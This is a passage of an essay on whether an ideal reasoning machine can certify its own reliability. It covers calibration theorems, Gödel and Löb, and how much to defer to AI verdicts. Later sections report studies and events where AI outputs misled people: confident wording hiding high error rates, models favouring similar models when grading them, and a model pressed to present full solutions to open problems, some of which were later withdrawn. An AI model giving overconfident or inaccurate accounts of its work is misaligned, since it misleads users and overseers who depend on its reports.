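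Another reply is to reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability of at least one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject this rule. Without it, a reasoner may doubt that it will reach the truth in the long run. Gong and colleagues object that a reasoner with the "modest" probabilities Elga proposes can become certain of something false.

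Dawid's theorem is less of a problem for a machine than for a person. Dawid thought the conflict would be harmless if the forecaster were a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people would change or discard the system if it proved miscalibrated. The ideal machine's makers could do the same, since they could doubt its probabilities even if the machine could not coherently doubt them itself.

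The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns how each forecast turned out before making the next one. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without this feedback, a coherent reasoner expects to be calibrated on a set of similar questions only if it considers them independent.

Suppose a machine uses a single old grammar book to answer 1,000 questions about an extinct language. It estimates a 50% chance that the book is reliable, in which case 90% of its answers will be right, and a 50% chance that it is not, in which case only 50% will be. So it gives every answer a 70% probability of being right. But it is almost certain that the share of right answers will be about either 90% or 50%, not 70%. Such a machine can coherently predict that it will be miscalibrated and explain why. If an expert marked the first 20 answers, the machine could probably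 tell which case it was in and adjust its confidence.

Even genuine calibration can require very little knowledge. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes a method by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that can be used to forecast the weather without any knowledge of meteorology. The method rounds each forecast up or down at random, and it is almost sure to be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, provided that the outcomes can't depend on the rounding.

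### A system that vouches for its own proofs

In mathematics, a machine can offer proofs instead of probabilities. A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check whether a proof follows them. It is *consistent* if no contradiction follows from its axioms and rules. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

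The logician Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. To show that its own proofs can be trusted, a system would have to prove, for every claim P, that "if the system can prove P, then P is true". Löb showed that the system can prove this statement only when it can also prove P itself.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences from statements about numbers. Let L be a sentence that means "if the system can prove L, then P is true", and suppose that the system can prove "if the system can prove P, then P is true". It can then reach P as follows:

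1. Suppose the system can prove L. It can then also prove that it has proved L, and combining these two results gives a proof of P. So if it can prove L, it can prove P.
2. By the supposition about P, whatever the system can prove about P is true. So if it can prove L, then P is true.
3. That is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
4. It can check that it has proved L. Together with L itself, this proves P.

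Gödel's theorem follows when P is "0 = 1". Since 0 is not equal to 1, the statement "if the system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that the system can't prove 0 = 1, which means it is consistent. If the system could prove that statement, it could also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, including its own consistency. If a machine worked as a formal system covered by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof of its own consistency would show that it was inconsistent. By contrast, under Dawid's theorem every coherent forecaster is equally confident that it is well calibrated, whether or not its forecasts are any good.

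A system can sometimes be proved consistent using principles from outside it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic using a principle that arithmetic cannot prove. But anyone who doubted the consistency of arithmetic could doubt that principle too.

Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, but they don't prevent the machine from estimating its error rate, because that doesn't require proving that all its answers are right. Suppose mathematicians check a random sample of 1,000 of its answers and find 20 mistakes. The machine can estimate that about 2% of its answers of this kind are wrong, and standard statistics put the true rate between about 1% and 3%. If they had found no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

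The machine cannot certify the reasoning behind the estimate, but neither can a human statistician, and we don't normally ignore error rates for that reason. A more serious limitation is that the estimate, like any based on checked answers, is of little use for judging answers to open questions.

Present language models are also not formal systems of this kind, because their answers don't follow from a fixed set of axioms and sometimes contradict each other. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't explain errors such as an invented birthday for a schoolteacher, which result from how the model was trained.

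### Theories that nobody had conceived

A machine could have a low error rate on all the questions people can mark and still be wrong about a deep scientific theory. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that later replaced theirs, even though the evidence at the time also supported those later theories. He called this the problem of *unconceived alternatives* and concluded that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

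Stanford's main example is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which he called gemmules, and that these collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. On this theory, a child has her father's nose because hers grew partly from particles that his gave off. Stanford argues that Darwin did not consider the alternative that father and child both developed from the same hereditary material, which passes down the generations.

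Darwin's cousin Francis Galton transfused blood between rabbits of different colours and found no effect on their offspring. He later proposed a theory of the kind Darwin had missed. August Weismann developed it further in the 1880s and 1890s, but he assumed that the hereditary material is divided up as an embryo grows, so that a skin cell gets only the part needed to make skin. Stanford argues that Weismann, in turn, missed the possibility biologists now accept, that almost every cell keeps a full set of genes but uses only some of them.

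These failures differ from the error about chromosomes. In 1950, any biologist could have imagined that humans had 46 chromosomes instead of 48, and a better count was enough to correct the mistake. Darwin, however, would have needed a new idea before he could look for the right evidence.

Missing theories also make it hard to say how confident anyone should be in the theories we have. Suppose a biologist gives theory A a 25% chance, theory B a 25% chance and "some theory that nobody has thought of" a 50% chance. An experiment then produces a result that had a 90% chance if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true. If the result would have been impossible under the missing theory, the probability of A rises to

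0.25 × 0.9 ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 90%

But if the missing theory also gave the result a 90% chance, the probability of A is only

0.25 × 0.9 ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 32%

The biologist can't tell which figure is closer, because nobody knows what the missing theory predicts. She also has no obvious way to choose the 50% she started with.

Some critics of Stanford say that science has changed too much for nineteenth-century failures to be evidence about today's theories. Far more scientists now look for alternatives, and with much better instruments. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach has pointed out that most of the scientific work ever done is recent, and that the best current theories have survived it. This is a good reason to expect fewer failures than in Darwin's time. But if scientists all learn from the same textbooks, thousands of them may miss the same alternative.

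Other critics point out that new theories often keep part of the old ones. Darwin was right that parents pass on hereditary material in physical particles, although he was wrong about where the particles come from. So an unconceived alternative need not overturn everything in the present theory. But this point doesn't help much in deciding how far to trust that theory, because it is easier to see which parts were right after the replacement has arrived.

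The argument is strongest when scientists infer hidden causes by eliminating rival explanations. It gives much less reason to doubt that the heart pumps blood, which doctors can observe in many independent ways.

The ideal machine would have some advantages over Darwin. It would know every published theory, so it could not overlook an alternative just because it appeared in an obscure journal. It could combine ideas from fields whose researchers never read each other's work, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's disease. It could also propose and compare many thousands of hypotheses without getting attached to any of them.

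The machine couldn't consider every possible hypothesis. Some hypotheses can be written as a computer program of only 300 bits, about as much data as 38 characters of text, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible programs of that length. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the machine would have to choose which hypotheses to examine. If it learned from the human record how to choose, it might favour hypotheses that resemble those people have already proposed. Running a million copies of the machine would not help much if they all favoured the same ones.

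A historical test could show whether a machine is better than past scientists at conceiving of alternative theories. Researchers could train one only on text from before 1868, give it the evidence that Darwin had and see whether it suggests that parents and children develop from the same hereditary material. Their questions would have to avoid hinting at the answer. If they repeated the test for 20 past discoveries and the machine proposed the later theory in 14 of them, this would be good evidence that it can conceive of alternatives that people missed. It would also give a rough estimate of how often the machine misses the theory that scientists later adopt. But the test could include only theories that people eventually thought of, and those may be easier to conceive of than the rest.

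## How much weight a confident verdict deserves

A machine cannot fully certify its own reliability, so its users have to decide how much to believe it. When it reports 95% confidence that a claim is true, they also need to know how likely the claim was beforehand and how often such verdicts have been right on similar questions.

### What a verdict does to an unlikely claim

Suppose a machine judges 10,000 proposed remedies for a disease, and 100 of them (1%) work. It endorses 90% of the remedies that work and 10% of those that don't, which comes to 90 that work and 990 that don't. A remedy it endorses therefore has a 90 in 1,080 chance of working, or about 8%.

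Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (share of true claims asserted ÷ share of false claims asserted)

This machine's endorsement multiplies the odds of any claim by nine. Here the odds go from 1/99 to 9/99, or 1 to 11, while a claim that started at 50% would rise to 90%. To make a 1% claim more likely than not, the machine would have to endorse fewer than about 1 in 110 of the useless remedies. To raise that claim to 95%, the machine could endorse only about 1 in 2,100 of them.

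The viewers in Murphy's story, who dismissed the machine's advice in two seconds, could therefore reasonably start with a low probability. Their only mistake would have been to start at zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

This calculation treats the verdict like a medical test, whose result doesn't depend on how common the disease is. But a machine that states a probability may already have allowed for how few remedies work. If it is calibrated on remedies of this kind, a listener who multiplies the odds by 1/99 counts the rarity of working remedies twice. She can tell which kind of machine she has only by looking at verdicts that somebody has checked.

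### One track record for two kinds of question

Those checked verdicts can mislead her if they mix easy and hard questions. Suppose that when the machine gives a verdict at 95% confidence, it is right 98% of the time on settled questions and 60% of the time on open ones. Of 1,000 past verdicts at 95%, 921 were on settled questions, and about 903 of those were right. The other 79 were on questions that were open at the time, and about 47 were right. That makes 950 right in total, so the machine looks perfectly calibrated, but its 95% figure is 35 percentage points too high on open questions.

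A listener who knows that the question is open should use 60%. If she thinks the question is equally likely to be open or settled, she should use 79%. By the penalty rule described earlier, acting on a 60% chance is worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake is less than 1.5 times the gain from success. At 98%, the loss could be up to 49 times the gain.

The 60% would be hard to measure because few open questions get settled. If 20 of the machine's verdicts on such questions had been settled and 12 were right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. The questions settled first are also probably easier than the rest.

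### Adopting the machine's probability

The simplest rule of deference is to adopt the machine's probability, so if it gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, the listener does too. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar principle in 1984 for a person's own future opinions.

The rule fails when the source is uncertain about itself. Suppose a laboratory has installed either version A or version B of a machine. Version A gives an 80% probability that it is version A, and version B gives a 30% probability that it is version A. An engineer who reads an internal figure of 80% can be certain that the machine is version A, because only version A produces that figure. If she followed the rule, she would be only 80% sure. The machine cannot draw the same conclusion as the engineer if it has no reliable access to its own figures. The problem also affects other subjects. If only version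 A has sound medical training, its doubt about which version it is will affect its medical probabilities.

Adam Elga proposed a repair in *The Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock and the New Rational Reflection Principle* (2013). The listener should adopt the probability that the source would have after learning what its own probabilities are. If m stands for the machine's probabilities, the two rules are:

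- Simple rule: listener's probability of a claim, given that the machine's probabilities are m = m(claim)
- Elga's rule: listener's probability of a claim, given that the machine's probabilities are m = m(claim, given that the machine's probabilities are m)

Once version A learned that it had given the figure of 80%, it would conclude that it was version A. Its probability would rise to 100%, the same as the engineer's.

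Kevin Dorst and four colleagues argue in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that this repair is too weak. A forecaster might give a 10% chance of rain before every wet day and a 90% chance before every dry one. Anyone who knows the pattern will take "90%" to mean a dry day, and the forecaster would conclude the same if it knew the pattern and then learned its own figure. This satisfies Elga's rule, even though the forecasts are backwards.

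Under their own principle, Total Trust, a listener who learns that the machine is at least 80% sure of a claim should be at least 80% sure of it too. The same applies to every other threshold and to estimates of quantities such as prices. The engineer passes the 80% test because her certainty exceeds 80%. Someone who knows the backward forecaster fails it, because a forecast of at least 90% makes her certain that it won't rain.

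Dorst and colleagues prove that this principle is equivalent to being willing to base any decision on the source's probabilities instead of one's own. It is also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every suitable measure of accuracy.

Deferring to the machine's stated confidence is hard to justify if it is right only 60% of the time when it claims 95% on open questions. A listener could accept its figures on settled questions and correct them on open ones, but the principle of deference doesn't tell her which questions are which. The machine's assurance that it is well calibrated wouldn't help, because Dawid's theorem shows that every coherent forecaster is certain of its own calibration.

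### Should the verdict replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers who write about expertise debate the related question of what people should do with their own reasons once an authority has given a judgement. Linda Zagzebski argues that a human authority's judgement should replace those reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the corresponding view about machines AI Preemptionism and rejects it.

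The main case for the view is the track-record argument. Suppose a machine gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and a user gets 70% right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34% of questions, with the machine right on 27% and the user right on 7%, so the machine is right in about four out of five disagreements. If the user has no other way to tell which disagreements she is right about, she lowers her expected accuracy every time she overrules the machine.

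But sometimes the user does have something else to go on. The ferryman may know little about most subjects but almost always be right about his own sandbank. Suppose a user has first-hand knowledge on 5% of questions, and on those she is right 99% of the time while the machine is right only half the time. If always following the machine would make her right 90% of the time, overruling it on those questions alone raises her accuracy to about 92.5%.

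Lange accepts that the machine's verdict should carry great weight but makes three objections to letting it replace everything else. First, users may wrongly assume that a successful system has already considered their own evidence. Second, a system that also selects what people read can make it hard for them to notice when it misleads them. He thinks this is worse with machines than with human authorities because machines show no hesitation or self-doubt. Third, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left to work from.

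The point about hesitation is weaker now that some models often decline to answer, though their stated doubts can be unreliable. The first objection is the strongest against the ideal machine. Because the machine has read everything, users would be especially likely to assume that it had considered the things they know, even things nobody has written down.

Lange proposes that the user should treat the verdict as one reason among others. She should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of four situations:

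- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The user defers to the machine unless one of the four grounds applies, and the rule doesn't specify how much weight the verdict keeps when one does. Lange's "total evidence" view is therefore closer to the view he rejects than its label suggests. The list of grounds is still useful because it helps her know what to look for. Lange thinks that few current systems meet his conditions for authority, although well-tested programs for reading medical images come close.

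Lange draws on Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), which argues that some AI systems could be authorities. On the account Lange takes up, authority depends on whether the source is reliable and much better placed than the user to find the truth. This is a reply to the obvious objection that an authority must have beliefs and intend to communicate them.

Others deny that this is enough. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, but that a person who uses one skillfully can form a hybrid with it that can be an expert and an authority. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) argue more narrowly that medical AI offers statistically accurate correlations, while doctors also want to know what causes an illness. They conclude that medical AI should remain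 a tool under the authority of medical practice.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "authority". People rightly trust a thermometer's reading over their own sense of temperature, even though a thermometer understands nothing. Someone who denies that a machine is an authority can still give its verdicts a 90% chance of being right. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis at Virginia Tech, tries to avoid the problem by treating AI systems *as if* they were human witnesses, without claiming that they have beliefs or intentions. The user can then ask how far she would trust a person with the same record.

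### A verdict that contradicts nearly everyone

These positions lead to different advice when a machine's answer contradicts almost all the experts. Suppose that in 1950, when every textbook gave the human chromosome number as 48, a machine counted the chromosomes in published photographs of human cells and reported 46 with 95% confidence.

A preemptionist who recognised the machine as an authority on biology would have believed it and been right. People who took the same attitude towards the machine in Murphy's story would be committed to abandoning intensive agriculture. The preemptionist can object that the machine has no track record on how a species should live. But then preemptionism offers no guidance on this question, since it applies only after people have recognised an authority.

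Under Lange's rule, the biologists' disagreement would be a reason to withhold deference if they were as reliable as the machine. A listener would then have to weigh the two sides herself. A thousand biologists who all took the number from the same few counts would add little evidence beyond those counts, but one who had prepared her own slides might have evidence that the machine lacked. As machines improve, though, fewer people will be "comparably reliable", so disagreement will less often be a reason to withhold deference. The ideal machine might have no equal on any settled question. Lange's safeguard for questions outside the validated field would then matter most, and it would cover the advice about agriculture.

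*Experts or Authorities?* argues that the machine's announcement of 46 chromosomes would gain authority only when a competent biologist had made it part of her own work, for instance by examining the photographs. This is sensible advice about chromosomes, but it is less helpful for agriculture, where no person understands enough to judge the machine's advice. Treating the machine as a human witness leads to similar results. Colleagues would ask a cell biologist who announced 46 to show them her slides, and few people would give up farming because a brilliant structural engineer told them to.

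A listener can also act without deciding what to believe. If she gives the textbooks a 99% chance of being right, and the machine endorses 90% of true corrections and 10% of false ones, its announcement raises the chance that they are wrong from 1% to about 8%. She should still bet on 48, but 8% is more than enough to justify spending an afternoon at a microscope to check, though the advice about agriculture can't be tested that quickly.

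### How people read a machine's confidence

All of this assumes that listeners know how sure the machine is. Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested this assumption in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). They showed people multiple-choice and short-answer questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, measured from its internal probabilities.

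In the study, people who read the explanations that models normally write overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model's internal confidence was. The explanations therefore left readers with worse calibration and discrimination than the model had internally.

Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, for example by opening with an admission of uncertainty when that confidence was low, both gaps narrowed. This is encouraging because the model had no new information. The rewording conveyed the internal confidence that the usual explanations had hidden, so the improvement is limited by how well that confidence tracks accuracy.

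Other experiments show that the wording matters. Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine (*"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 2024). When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

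Models seldom volunteer phrases that express how certain they are. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, 47% of the answers that models marked as confident were wrong. They also found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty, so readers may treat a plain statement much like a confident one. The ratings that developers use in post-training may add to the problem, because the team found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

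These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, which gave answers like "I don't know" less often than today's do. Readers may have changed less than models have. If they take a plain statement as a sign of confidence, a model that expresses uncertainty only some of the time could still mislead them the rest of the time.

People who pass on a machine's results can also add confidence of their own. When GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open in 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". Weil later deleted the post. Anyone who read only the announcement could judge Weil's confidence but not the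 model's.

### When several models agree

A cautious user might put the same question to several models and believe the answer if they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. If they pick wrong options at random, they choose the same one in a third of those cases, or about 1.3% of all questions. When they agree, their answer is therefore right about 98% of the time.

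Elliot Kim and colleagues found that real models are much less independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), they compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job application screening test. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same design, made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs were different.

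Suppose our two models still get 80% right each but tend to miss the same questions, so that both are right on 72% of questions and both are wrong on 12%. Suppose also that they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those joint errors, or 7.2% of all questions. An answer they agree on is then right about 91% of the time. That is better than the 80% for one model alone, but about 9% of the agreed answers are wrong instead of 2%.

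In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that a model grading other models' answers favours models similar to itself. If a user asks a second model to check the first, its approval may therefore partly reflect the similarity between the two models.

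Shared training text is a likely cause, though these studies do not isolate it. Developers train their models on much of the same internet, and sometimes on text that other models wrote. If ten models learned from the biology books of 1950, all ten would answer that humans have 48 chromosomes, and their agreement would be almost no better evidence than one answer. Ten copies of the ideal machine would have the same weakness, because each has read the whole record. A single new count of chromosomes would be better evidence than any number of copies, because it could come out differently if the record was wrong.

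### Proofs that a computer can check

A listener can sometimes test a claim without relying on the machine's confidence. In biology this may take new measurements, but a mathematical proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language.

The largest trial of this so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written mostly by an unreleased model. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was including versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone states a theorem in Lean and spells out every step of the proof. A program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof or how sure they were.

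Fewer than half of the results have such proofs, though the share depends on what people count. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports them for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the online repository's figure of about 42% of the main results.

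OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after publishing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and a construction used in the other two. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that all three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims and an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

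Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own internal audit, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Either way, the three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only the fatal errors that people had found in the first day, so they should not be read as an error rate of 0.4%.

Mathematicians have since made slow progress with the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in Lean and number theory, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, and that he expected other mathematicians to take time to accept the results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems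 and found it unintelligible. In late November, Infobae quoted Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His expectation is informed, but the number of sound proofs is still unknown.

Asking another model is a poor substitute. When Information Age asked OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, the model dismissed at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". A reader who cannot follow the proof cannot tell whether the model judged it correctly or only relied on the fact that most claimed solutions to famous problems are wrong.

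The model that wrote the manuscripts also had little chance to report that it couldn't solve a problem. According to thezvi, it was instructed to resolve each problem and present a full solution, even if the problem was "open". OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The company has not released the failures, though Sutherland thinks it should. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how often the model produced a confident but wrong proof, which a reader would need to know to judge its next unchecked proof.

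A successful Lean check can greatly raise a listener's confidence. Suppose 60% of a machine's claimed proofs of open problems are right. Of the right ones, 90% pass the check, while 2% of the wrong ones pass because someone has mistranslated the theorem. Passing then multiplies the odds that a proof is right by 45, from 1.5:1 to 67.5:1, which is a probability of about 98.5%.

The significance of a missing check depends on why it is missing. If people had tried equally hard to formalise every proof, the 60% would fall to about 13% for a proof they failed to formalise. If nobody had tried yet, it would stay at 60%. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so a missing one could mean that an attempt failed or that nobody had tried yet.

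Mistranslation is a danger because Lean checks only the theorem someone types in. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a square number" is true, since there are no such primes, and a computer would accept a proof of it. If a programmer accidentally adds conditions that nothing can meet, the formal version of a deep conjecture can become true for the same reason. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They see little room for error in the most celebrated result, though, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

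The written paper can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes such a case in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which the company had announced in September. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code, which the computer checked, doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, so no computer had checked the argument that the paper's readers see. Hansen believes that the code contains a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

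Errors can also spread between papers, as the withdrawals showed. Leech and colleagues point out that the claimed solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other results in the same release that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three proofs had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 73% chance.

Formal checking is getting easier quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Experts accepted the result, but they had found many errors in Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks. The checks also help human mathematicians. While formalising one enormous theorem, the company Axiom Math reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Many of the unchecked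 manuscripts may therefore soon get Lean proofs, although people will still have to confirm that the formal statements mean what they should.

Listeners can use such a check only if they have the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous problem in mathematical physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and the company has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.
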